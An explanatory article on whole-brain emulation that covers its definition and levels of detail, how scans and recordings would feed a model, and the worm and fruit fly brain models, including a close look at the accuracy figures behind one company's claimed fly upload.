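# Whole-brain emulation and uploaded minds as a basis for AI systems

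## What a whole-brain emulation is and how one would be made

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the inner workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does, and for the same reasons. Making one is informally called "uploading". Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford in 2007, gave the idea its standard technical form. The plan is to scan one brain's structure in detail, build a software model from the scan and run the model on suitable hardware. If the brain is human, the running model is an emulated person (also an "upload" or "em"), and the biological person whose brain was scanned is the original.

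Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Researchers have built a few early models of the whole brains of a roundworm, a larval fish and a fruit fly, as well as models of parts of rodent brains. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (October 2025), written after he had led a year-long survey of the field, Schons counts none of them as fully accurate biologically.

A whole-brain emulation copies the brain's network of cells. A neuron receives signals from other cells, and when these push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs down its output fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, junctions where a spike releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength and change with use, and this plasticity is how a brain learns and remembers. Other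 chemicals spread more widely and alter how whole groups of neurons respond, an effect called neuromodulation. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. A simulation mimics outward results; an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them. In a footnote they give a strict version. Let a system have a state x that changes under a rule f, given inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into outputs O:

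x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and read-out G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f when the states of the two systems are matched up. An emulation must therefore reach its outputs by the same steps as the original, which a simulation need not do.

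Read literally, this standard is too strict for brains. Two runs of a chaotic system drift apart even when they start from almost the same point, and three neurons are enough to produce chaos. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a looser standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done. Testing an emulation then means comparing what it does with a range of things the original could have done, rather than with exactly what the original did next.

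The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* keeps the distinction and states that an emulation reproduces causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Whether a model counts as an emulation therefore depends on the level chosen. A model may reproduce the brain's causal workings at the level of spikes and still get the chemistry inside each cell wrong, or leave it out.

### How much detail

The 2008 roadmap sorts the choices into eleven levels, a scheme the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous level and adds more.

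| Level | Kind of model | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each brain area as one unit, with its links to other areas |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes, firing properties and the changing state of synapses |
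| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those units sit |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
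| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Levels near the top of the table need little computing power but a great deal of understanding, because the modeller has to know what a brain area computes before writing a program that computes it. Levels near the bottom rely on better-understood physics but require far more measurement and calculation, and level 11 may be out of reach for any computer. The level also determines the scan resolution needed. The thinnest axons are around 50 nanometres across, so tracing them takes images with a resolution of about 5 nanometres.

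Fidelity depends on the level too. Averaging over a group of neurons loses the particular connections that make one brain different from another, and Fiala thought level 4 was the lowest that could capture an individual. Other participants put that minimum at level 5. Answers to an informal poll at the workshop centered on levels 4 to 6, though two people hoped a coarser level would be enough and two suspected the first emulations would need level 8 or 9. The roadmap thanks thirteen participants by name, so the poll reflects the opinion of a small invited group, and no experiment has since settled the question.

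Whole-brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds that somewhere between atoms and whole brain areas there is a level below which details matter only through a few summary quantities. Computers have such a level. To emulate an old computer, one needs its bits and the rules for changing them, and can ignore the electrons. Turbulent fluids have no such level, so predicting the large swirls means calculating the small ones. Whether the brain has one is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, which shows that small disturbances can grow into differences in behaviour. They accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain has no such level.

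If a cut-off does exist, the modeller would not need to know how a brain produces thought, only what its parts are and how each part responds to its neighbours from moment to moment. That is the main attraction of the approach, although *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concedes that some higher-level understanding is necessary, if only to know which data to collect and whether the result works.

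### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

Seventeen years later the authors of the 2025 survey tried to say what a model must contain before it deserves the name. Their work exists in two editions. The criteria here come from the later website edition, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. A minimal brain emulation must

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
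- take its wiring from an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses;
- represent a diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single electrical unit;
- run on the timescale at which neurons spike.

The editions define "whole brain" differently. The preprint requires 90% of the neurons, while the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. By Schons's count, the best-known model of the fruit fly brain has about 127,000 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or 91%, which meets the preprint's threshold but not the website's.

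According to the preprint, meeting the baseline criteria only qualifies a model as a candidate, and faithfulness is a separate, quantitative matter of how well the model's predictions match the animal. The 2008 roadmap is more demanding because it grades a model's results as well as its components. Its levels run from a model that shows brain-like activity, such as sleep or waking, through one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, to one whose activity resembles a particular brain more than any other. The levels above these are filling a person's social role, having a mind, and being the same person.

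The minimal criteria also don't require plasticity. A model can satisfy all five with every synapse fixed at the strength it had when the brain was scanned. Such a frozen emulation can react but cannot learn or form a lasting memory. The 2026 forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, written with help from a language model, estimates that a frozen emulation would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and not much longer. The reasoning is sound enough, though the figure is not a measurement. Some changes in synapses take hundreds of milliseconds and others take hours, and over days and weeks the brain grows new synapses and prunes old ones. The slower the change, the less is known about its rules, partly because the microscopes that resolve a synapse destroy it, so nobody can use them to observe the same synapse twice.

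In his own guide, Schons sets a higher standard than the report's minimum. He lists the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulatory systems and a virtual body among the components of a "biologically faithful" emulation. The report's minimum is better read as a lower bound that some models might reach soon.

### From a living brain to a running model

Making an emulation takes four steps: recording activity in a living brain, mapping structure in dead tissue, fitting a model to both, and connecting the model to a body.

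Researchers have to record neural activity first. In calcium imaging, they give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as happens when the cell fires, and film the glow through a microscope. The method can follow about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but it typically captures 1 to 30 frames a second and blurs many individual spikes together. Electrodes record spikes to the millisecond, but only from hundreds or a few thousand cells at a time. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond directly to voltage, may eventually combine the scale of calcium imaging with the precision of electrodes. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the post that announced the survey, voltage imaging already resolves single spikes in tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish.

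By the 95% standard, nobody has yet recorded a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any species. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the nearest attempts reached about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and about half of the worm's neurons. These recordings also capture mostly electrical activity. Sensors exist for only a small share of the chemicals involved in neuromodulation.

The structural map comes from a scan that destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, then image it in slices about 30 nanometres thick. The established method is electron microscopy, which uses a beam of electrons instead of light. Software stacks the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has split one neuron or merged two. The images show shape but almost no chemistry, so synapses with different receptor proteins can look identical.

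Expansion microscopy captures the same detail with a light microscope. The tissue is embedded in a gel that swells in every direction until it is 16 to 24 times its original width, which makes features visible that were too small before. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular proteins in the same sample, four to six in each imaging pass, which supplies some of the chemical information that electron microscopy misses. Expansion microscopy is newer, and the complete connectomes of the worm and the adult fly came from electron microscopy.

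Fitting the model combines the two kinds of data, and it is the step where emulation is hardest to distinguish from simulation. The modeller first chooses a neuron model. The simplest spiking model is a point neuron, which adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires and resets when it reaches a threshold. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into segments, each with its own voltage, so it can include calculations that happen in the cell's branches. This takes about a hundred times as much computation, according to the forum memo. The connectome then determines which neurons connect, but not how strongly one neuron drives another or how quickly each responds. The modeller has to estimate those numbers, ideally from recordings of the same animal, though such matched data are rare.

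Many different settings of a brain model's parameters can produce much the same overall activity. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* raises this problem, called parameter degeneracy, about a large model of rat cortex, but it applies generally. A model with the right wiring and the wrong connection strengths could match every recording and still work differently inside, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation. The best remedy is to interfere with the brain. With optogenetics, experimenters make chosen neurons sensitive to light, switch them on or off, and see whether the model predicts what follows.

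A further problem in mammals is that light scatters in tissue. In a mouse, it gives sharp images of single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres, so most of the brain is out of view. The survey proposes learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying the result to larger brains whose structure alone is known. A human emulation made this way would depend on rules worked out largely in other species. Whether those rules carry over to humans is perhaps the largest scientific uncertainty in the plan.

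The last step is embodiment. The model's output has to drive a real or virtual body, and the model has to receive light, sound, touch and ideally hormones in a form its neurons can use. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that emulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough. Embodiment also tests the earlier steps, because experimenters can use a stumbling body to identify measurements they still lack.

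### The difference from a language model

The wiring of a whole-brain emulation is copied from brain tissue, and its behaviour is supposed to follow from that wiring. A language model instead begins with random numbers, which are adjusted during training on a vast quantity of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. No step of this training uses measurements of a brain, and the network's "neurons" have little in common with biological cells.

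A language model is not an emulation, but whether it is a *simulation* of a brain is less clear. Schons has answered both ways. He told the Allen Institute, the Seattle research organisation where one of his co-authors works, that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, he says they are not, because they process information differently from brains, much as an aeroplane flies without a bird's muscles and feathers. Under the formal definition, a simulation needs a target. A model trained on one person's diary, the survey's example, has a target and may simulate that person's writing. A general chatbot is trained on the words of millions of people, so it has no particular brain to match.

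### Why people want one

Most scientists in the field want to use emulations as a research tool. A faithful model would let them run experiments that are impossible on a living brain. For example, they could stop the model, alter one synapse and restart it from the same state. In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute lists Alzheimer's disease, ALS and addiction among the conditions that such a model could help explain, and early drug testing among its uses.

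Others see emulation as a way to survive. Sandberg and Bostrom say it could allow back-up copies and "digital immortality" if it is affordable and worries about personal identity can be resolved.

The remaining motive is safer AI. An AI system built on a human brain might already have human values, which a system trained by other means has to acquire. Schons writes in his essay that this was his main reason for taking up the subject, but that he is now less certain of it because AI has advanced so quickly. The forum memo expresses doubt that emulations will arrive in time to matter.

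These aims require different kinds of emulation. A study of how neurons produce sleep, or of where a drug acts, may need only a generic brain of the right species, and for some questions the emulation need not be able to learn. Survival requires an emulation of a particular person, with their memories intact and the ability to form new ones. An emulated person working on AI safety would also have to learn on the job while remaining the person whose judgement others had trusted. This requires the rules of plasticity, which the minimal criteria omit.

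## The nematode worm and the limits of a wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. With only 302 neurons, it crawls, feeds, sleeps, follows smells to food and learns which smells to avoid. In 1986 the biologist John White and his colleagues published its connectome, the first of any animal. An ordinary home computer can run a model of that size, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm. Schons lists this among the standard objections to whole-brain emulation. The objection is that if forty years have not been enough for 302 neurons, there is little reason to expect success with a larger brain.

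Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT who hopes to build a digital brain from data on small animals, draws a narrower conclusion in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026). He thinks the failure shows that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. The failure alone is weak evidence for this, because few people have tried, and they have had little money. Direct measurements of how signals travel through living worms are much stronger evidence, and they mostly support his conclusion.

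### The first connectome

White's group traced each neuron with coloured pens through a stack of printed electron microscope images. They had hoped to use a computer, but theirs had only 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the task. The work took 15 years. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the resulting wiring diagram has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let electrical current pass directly from one cell to the next.

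The map was a composite of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. It had a large gap in the nerve cord that runs along the worm's belly. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), Varshney and colleagues criticised earlier researchers for trying to fill this gap by assuming that a few well-traced neurons were typical of the rest.

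Biologists now have about ten connectomes from individual worms. The same neurons appear in each, in much the same places, but as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Nobody knows how much of this variation a model has to reproduce. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (Emmons, 2024) examines the newest maps of both sexes and still describes the functions of many neurons as unknown.

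### What the wiring leaves out

Running a model from a connectome requires the strength, speed and sign of each synapse (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell). Modellers usually estimate a synapse's strength from its size and guess its sign from the genes active in the two cells. The guess can be wrong because many neurons send both kinds of signal. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but its overall effect on AIY is excitatory because it also releases a peptide.

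The wiring diagram also omits the properties of each neuron. How a cell responds to its inputs depends on the ion channels in its membrane, which electron microscopy does not show. In most worm neurons, the voltage seems to rise and fall smoothly rather than spike, although a few do produce spikes. The best way to measure a neuron's electrical responses is patch-clamp recording, in which an experimenter seals a fine electrode onto a single cell. In a worm, this means cutting through the tough outer layer and holding the animal still, so the method reaches only one or a few cells at a time, and recordings exist for only a small part of the nervous system. The neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder have written that without such information, nobody could work out the dynamics of even two neurons from the wiring diagram.

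Neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a matching receptor, even one the neuron doesn't touch. Monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin can spread in the same way. Tracing the physical connections between neurons cannot reveal these links.

Finally, a connectome does not contain the rules of plasticity, by which the worm learns from experience. The worm comes to prefer an odour it has encountered with food and to avoid a temperature it has encountered with hunger or harm.

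### The signal propagation atlas

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how much these omissions matter by stimulating neurons in living worms one at a time and watching which others responded.

The experimenters used worms with three genetic additions: a light-sensitive protein system that let a laser activate any neuron, a sensor for calcium imaging, and a set of coloured markers that identified each neuron by name. They held each worm still under a microscope and focused the laser on a spot the size of one neuron for a third or half of a second. Thirty seconds later they moved to another neuron, usually chosen at random, continuing for up to 40 minutes. They pooled the results from 113 worms.

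The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, counting A to B and B to A separately. Of these, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict statistical test for a functional connection, meaning that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. That figure is a lower bound, since many pairs had too few trials or too much noise to classify. Pairs joined by a synapse were more likely to pass the test than pairs several synapses apart, but a large fraction of the directly joined pairs met an equally strict test for having *no* functional connection.

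A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so synapse counts alone do not predict what the laser experiment should find. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation from the connectome. They took the strength of each connection from the anatomy and its sign from gene expression, made standard assumptions about timing, and then stimulated the simulated neurons one by one. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one, but the agreement over all pairs was poor. R² was below zero, which means the simulation's predictions were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response.

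To test whether wrong connection strengths and signs alone explained the simulation's poor match to the measurements, the researchers let an optimisation procedure choose the values that fit best, without adding any connection absent from the anatomy. The match improved but was still poor. This is the most telling result in the study, because it suggests that better estimates of synaptic strength would not be enough. However, the fit relied on simplifying assumptions about how neurons behave, which could account for part of the remaining error.

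Another part comes from signals outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release peptides and monoamines from their storage packets. The anatomical model predicted the responses of these worms better than those of normal worms, though still badly. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay quiet. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. Across the whole atlas, 53 pairs of neurons had a connection in normal worms but none in the mutants. Their signals travelled about as fast as others in the atlas, some in under a second, although biologists had thought peptides were mainly slow modulators.

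A model built from the laser measurements was also best at predicting which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm. The connectome simulation did less well, though somewhat better than synapse counts.

The atlas gives the total effect of one neuron on another over all routes, averaged over many animals, so it is not itself an emulation. For the same pair of neurons, the size, timing and sometimes even the sign of the response varied from trial to trial. The worms were immobile during the recordings, and the genetic additions had slowed their free crawling to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, against 0.15 for a normal worm. Because the laser activated only one neuron at a time, the data do not show how a cell combines simultaneous inputs.

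### The neuropeptide network

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the wireless neuropeptide connections that tracing cannot find. An earlier map, in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016), covered the monoamines but only some of the neuropeptides.

The newer map combines three kinds of data. The first comes from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible combinations of peptide and receptor, 461 of which produced a response. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues kept those that worked at low concentrations, which left 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. The second comes from a survey of gene activity in all 118 classes of worm neuron, which they used to find out which cells make which molecules. The survey was published in *Molecular topography of an entire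 nervous system* (Taylor, Santpere and colleagues, 2021). Every class had its own combination of peptide and receptor genes.

The team still had to decide how far a peptide can drift. If peptides reached only cells in physical contact with their source, 21 of the 23 receptors that the team checked would sit on at least one neuron that their peptide could never reach. The team therefore rejected that assumption and drew two versions of the map. The short-range version allows signals between neurons whose fibres run in the same bundle, and the mid-range version allows them anywhere within the same region of the body.

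Even the short-range peptide network contains 34% of all possible connections between neurons, and the mid-range network contains 44%, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic network. Only about one in twenty peptide connections joins neurons that a chemical synapse also joins. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but they have strong peptide connections to and from the rest of the nervous system. One type of interneuron and one type of oxygen-sensing neuron share 18 combinations of peptide and receptor.

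These are possible connections. A neuron that makes a peptide and another with the right receptor could communicate, but the map does not show whether they do, under what conditions, or with what effect. The map may also be incomplete, since only 51 of the worm's roughly 150 suspected peptide receptors have a known partner in the data. The atlas confirms the map in places. For instance, the three types of neuron that responded to RID all carry receptors for peptides that RID makes. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

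The implications for larger brains are less clear. Randi and colleagues point out that signalling by diffusion suits a very small animal, and that distance might make it slower or weaker in a mammal. But the human genome has about as many genes for peptide receptors as the worm's, and most if not all neurons in the mouse cortex appear to make several neuropeptides. Leaving neuropeptides out of a mammalian model would therefore be a risk, and nobody can yet estimate how large.

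### OpenWorm

Attempts to model the worm go back to the early 1990s, and the best known is OpenWorm, an international open-source project that started in 2011. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, wrote that the project aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They built the software in modules so that anyone could replace a part as better data arrived. Sarma and colleagues' 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes the two main modules: c302, which generates networks of neurons at a chosen level of detail, and Sibernetic, which computes how a soft body moves through fluid or gel. The project's members hoped that biologists would use the combined model to try experiments, such as deleting a set of synapses, before doing them on real worms.

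The simulated worm can perform basic locomotion, but it cannot navigate by smell or temperature, and it does not learn. In the version of the model that Sarma and colleagues described, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm could not sense its own movement. Recordings existed for only a few ion channels, and the modellers inferred the others from related channels in other species.

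Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, admire the work on the body and the muscles but consider the approach to the neurons a dead end. They argue that many different sets of neuron properties can produce the same realistic wriggle, a problem called parameter degeneracy, so nobody can infer the right set from the movement. They say it can't be inferred from recordings of ongoing neural activity either. If they are right, more modelling effort in the 2010s would not have produced an emulation, because the necessary measurements did not exist.

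### BAAIWorm

The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's group in Beijing published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse models and three-dimensional body, and simulates how the brain and environment affect each other.

The group first modelled single neurons, dividing each cell into compartments less than two micrometres long and giving it a selection from 14 types of ion channel. They could check the model against patch-clamp recordings for five neurons, which represented the sensory, intermediate, command and motor types. They gave each of the other neurons the settings of whichever type it resembled in function.

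They then connected the neurons with synapses and gap junctions along the cells' branches. The connectome determined where these went, but not their strengths. An optimisation procedure adjusted the connection weights and other parameters until the correlations between the simulated neurons' activity roughly matched those measured by calcium imaging in real worms, with a mean squared error of 0.076. The group did not strictly require each synapse to be excitatory or inhibitory as its neurotransmitter would suggest, so the procedure could find weights that work in the model but are wrong for the worm.

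The simulated worm's body is a mesh of 3,341 tetrahedra with 96 muscles in four rows of 24. The simulation simplifies the surrounding fluid by applying thrust and drag only to the body's surface, which lets it run in real time at 30 frames a second. The environment contains a gradient of food. As the worm moves, the food concentration at its head changes, the sensory neurons respond, the network drives the muscles, and the body moves again.

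BAAIWorm reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards food. When its developers removed the synapses, the gap junctions or the fine branches of the neurons, the network's activity broke down and the simulated worm moved forward badly. The crawl therefore depends on the simulated network rather than being built into the body, but the network may still work differently from a real worm's. Fitting can produce good movement from very unlikely parts. For example, other researchers have trained a simulated worm connectome to make a virtual fly body walk.

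Descriptions of BAAIWorm differ on its size. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, an announcement from Ma's own institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, gives the full 302 neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 136 and lists the complete network as future work. If the lower figure is right, the model has 45% of the worm's neurons, half of what the report requires of a whole-brain model. Neither account mentions a rule for changing the synaptic weights after the fitting stage. The weights appear to stay fixed while the simulated worm crawls, so the model would be at best a partial, frozen emulation.

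Models that do include every neuron have faced easier tests. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* (2023) models 302 multi-compartment neurons and 6,702 synapses, but no body. It stimulates the touch neurons and counts a behaviour as reproduced if most of the neurons associated with it become strongly active. The December 2025 paper *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* moves towards a harder test, though only for a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Its model receives the same one-at-a-time stimulation as the worms in the atlas, so the two sets of responses can be compared directly.

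### Perturbing every neuron

Haspel and 36 co-authors propose to collect the missing measurements systematically. They compare the worm to a microprocessor, which an engineer can simulate from a list of its transistors and how each one's output depends on its inputs (its "input-output function"). For the worm, the connectome and the neuron atlases already supply the list. The team would find the input-output function of every neuron and muscle cell, assemble these functions into a model, and connect it to a simulated body.

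Finding a function requires interfering with neurons as well as observing them. When two neurons are active together, only interference can show whether one drives the other or a third drives both. The experimenters would stimulate or silence each neuron, alone and in combinations, while recording all the others. No single worm could survive enough trials, but because every worm has the same identifiable neurons, the researchers could pool data from many animals and treat the differences between them as a range from which to draw the model's parameters. To succeed, the model would have to match the worm's behaviour, including its variability, under many kinds of conditions and disturbances.

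The functions would include the effects of neuropeptides without anyone having to trace them. They would not describe the chemistry inside a cell, so the emulation would go no lower than whole neurons. Haspel and colleagues leave several difficulties unresolved. A single worm neuron can process different signals in different branches, which one output trace might miss. It is also uncertain whether data pooled from many worms will fit together into a working whole. Learning is a further problem because their stated goal includes plasticity, and experience can change a neuron's input-output function after it has been measured.

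The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that the project expects to need thousands of hours of experiments and has published neither detailed figures nor a budget. For comparison, the atlas drew on at most 75 hours of recording from 113 worms. At the same rate of one stimulus every 30 seconds, stimulating each of the 45,451 possible pairs among 302 neurons once would take about 380 hours, and ten repeats would take 3,800. Stimulating every group of three once would take more than four years without a pause. Nobody could test all combinations, so the plan depends on choosing a small, informative share of them.

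*Discovering sparse control strategies in C. elegans* (2021) offers one way to choose which neurons to disturb. If each disturbance is small enough to keep the worm close to its normal behaviour, an experimenter needs to consider only pairs of neurons. In a minimal model of the worm's activity, a few combinations of "pivotal" neurons strongly affected how the whole network synchronised, and an experimenter could start with those. However, small disturbances may not reveal how the worm responds to large ones.

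Passive recording is easier but seems to need far more animals. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on calcium recordings from 284 worms, and the best network could predict a worm's activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates, from how quickly errors fell as data increased, that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then the network would be a simulation, because its training doesn't require it to produce its predictions through the same steps as the worm.

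## The fruit fly brain model in a virtual body

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, and it can fly, court, navigate over distances and form long-term memories. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Earlier maps had covered only parts of an adult fly's brain, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024).

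Seventeen months later, a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then eating, beside a display of flickering neurons. Many of the predictions made by the brain model behind the video have held up in living flies, but the model did not produce the leg movements that made the video striking. Other researchers soon made a virtual fly walk realistically using a worm's connectome instead of a fly's.

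### From wiring diagram to working model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire's connectome into a model by treating every neuron as the same simple device, a point neuron of the type called leaky integrate-and-fire. Two equations govern each one:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it receives from other neurons, also in millivolts. In the first equation, the input pushes the voltage away from rest while the leak, v − V_rest, pulls it back. The constant T, 20 milliseconds, sets how slowly the voltage responds. The second equation makes the input fade with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 millivolts and cannot respond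 for 2.2 milliseconds.

A spike in one neuron reaches the next after 1.8 milliseconds and adds a weight w to that neuron's g:

w = (number of synapses between the two) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The connectome supplies the number of synapses. The sign depends on the transmitter the first neuron releases, which software predicts from the appearance of its synapses in electron microscope images. Neurons that release acetylcholine excite their targets, and those that release GABA or glutamate inhibit them. Shiu and colleagues also counted dopamine, serotonin and octopamine neurons as excitatory, which is a crude way to treat neuromodulators. They tuned only the last factor, the effect of a single synapse, and took the other numbers from earlier measurements and models.

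Suppose a sugar-sensing neuron makes 100 synapses onto the next cell. One spike raises that cell's g by 27.5 millivolts, but the input fades so quickly that the voltage rises only about 4.3 millivolts, short of the 7 needed to fire. If a second spike arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, the two effects overlap and the cell fires about 3 milliseconds later. A single spike would make the cell fire only if the connection had about 160 synapses.

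When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, an earlier study by members of the same team, reports that the relay to the motor neurons in the real circuit is three or four synapses long. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at random moments, 100 times a second on average, and let the activity spread. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection weights at random, it fired in only 1 run out of 100.

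The team chose the 0.275 millivolts so that sugar would drive MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum, so MN9's response to sugar isn't a prediction. The model does predict which of its 127,400 neurons carry the signal. Experiments had already identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly showed all ten responding, and eight of them activating MN9. It did less well at finding the neurons required for feeding, identifying three of the five known types.

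The model's failures help show what it leaves out. A neuron type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by silencing a cell that inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, matters a great deal in real flies but hardly at all in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model, like worm models, omits. When they disabled a gene for processing neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if the whole neuron had been silenced.

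The best evidence for the model comes from its predictions of results that nobody knew in advance. Researchers had thought that taste neurons labelled by the receptor Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit MN9, though too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. When the team used light to activate the neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution but still responded to a strong one.

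In a separate circuit, two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, even though both seem to have enough synapses to activate it. Calcium imaging results matched the prediction.

### Where the 91% and 95% came from

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, cited "91% behavior accuracy" when he announced the upload. He did not explain the figure, and a reporter trained in animal behaviour wrote in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that they still did not know what it meant. It almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper, where 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could check agreed with experiment. Most of those predictions concern the effects of activating or silencing a type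 of neuron, and none involves a virtual body. By coincidence, the model also contains about 91% of the fly's neurons, because it uses an earlier release of the connectome. Most of the neurons missing from that release were photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

Of the 164 predictions, 106 appear to come from a single experiment. The team activated 106 types of neuron with light, one type at a time, and recorded whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would trigger the movement, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. In total, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, or 95%.

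This is probably where the other figure comes from. In his announcement, *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon's co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross said the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, and Futurism repeated the claim. The paper's main text does not report that figure.

Both percentages overstate how well the model predicts feeding, because most neurons do not trigger it. Only 14 of the 106 types did, so answering "no" every time would have been 87% accurate. A more useful result is that the model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, which would be very unlikely by guessing. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this experiment was 84%.

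Shiu and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on their assumptions. Making every synapse 30% stronger or weaker lowered the overall accuracy only to 88% or 85%. Treating glutamate as excitatory had a larger effect, raising the false-alarm rate in the 106-neuron experiment from 1% to 16% and stopping bitter tastes from inhibiting feeding. Glutamate can be excitatory or inhibitory in flies, and nobody can yet tell which it is at each connection across the brain.

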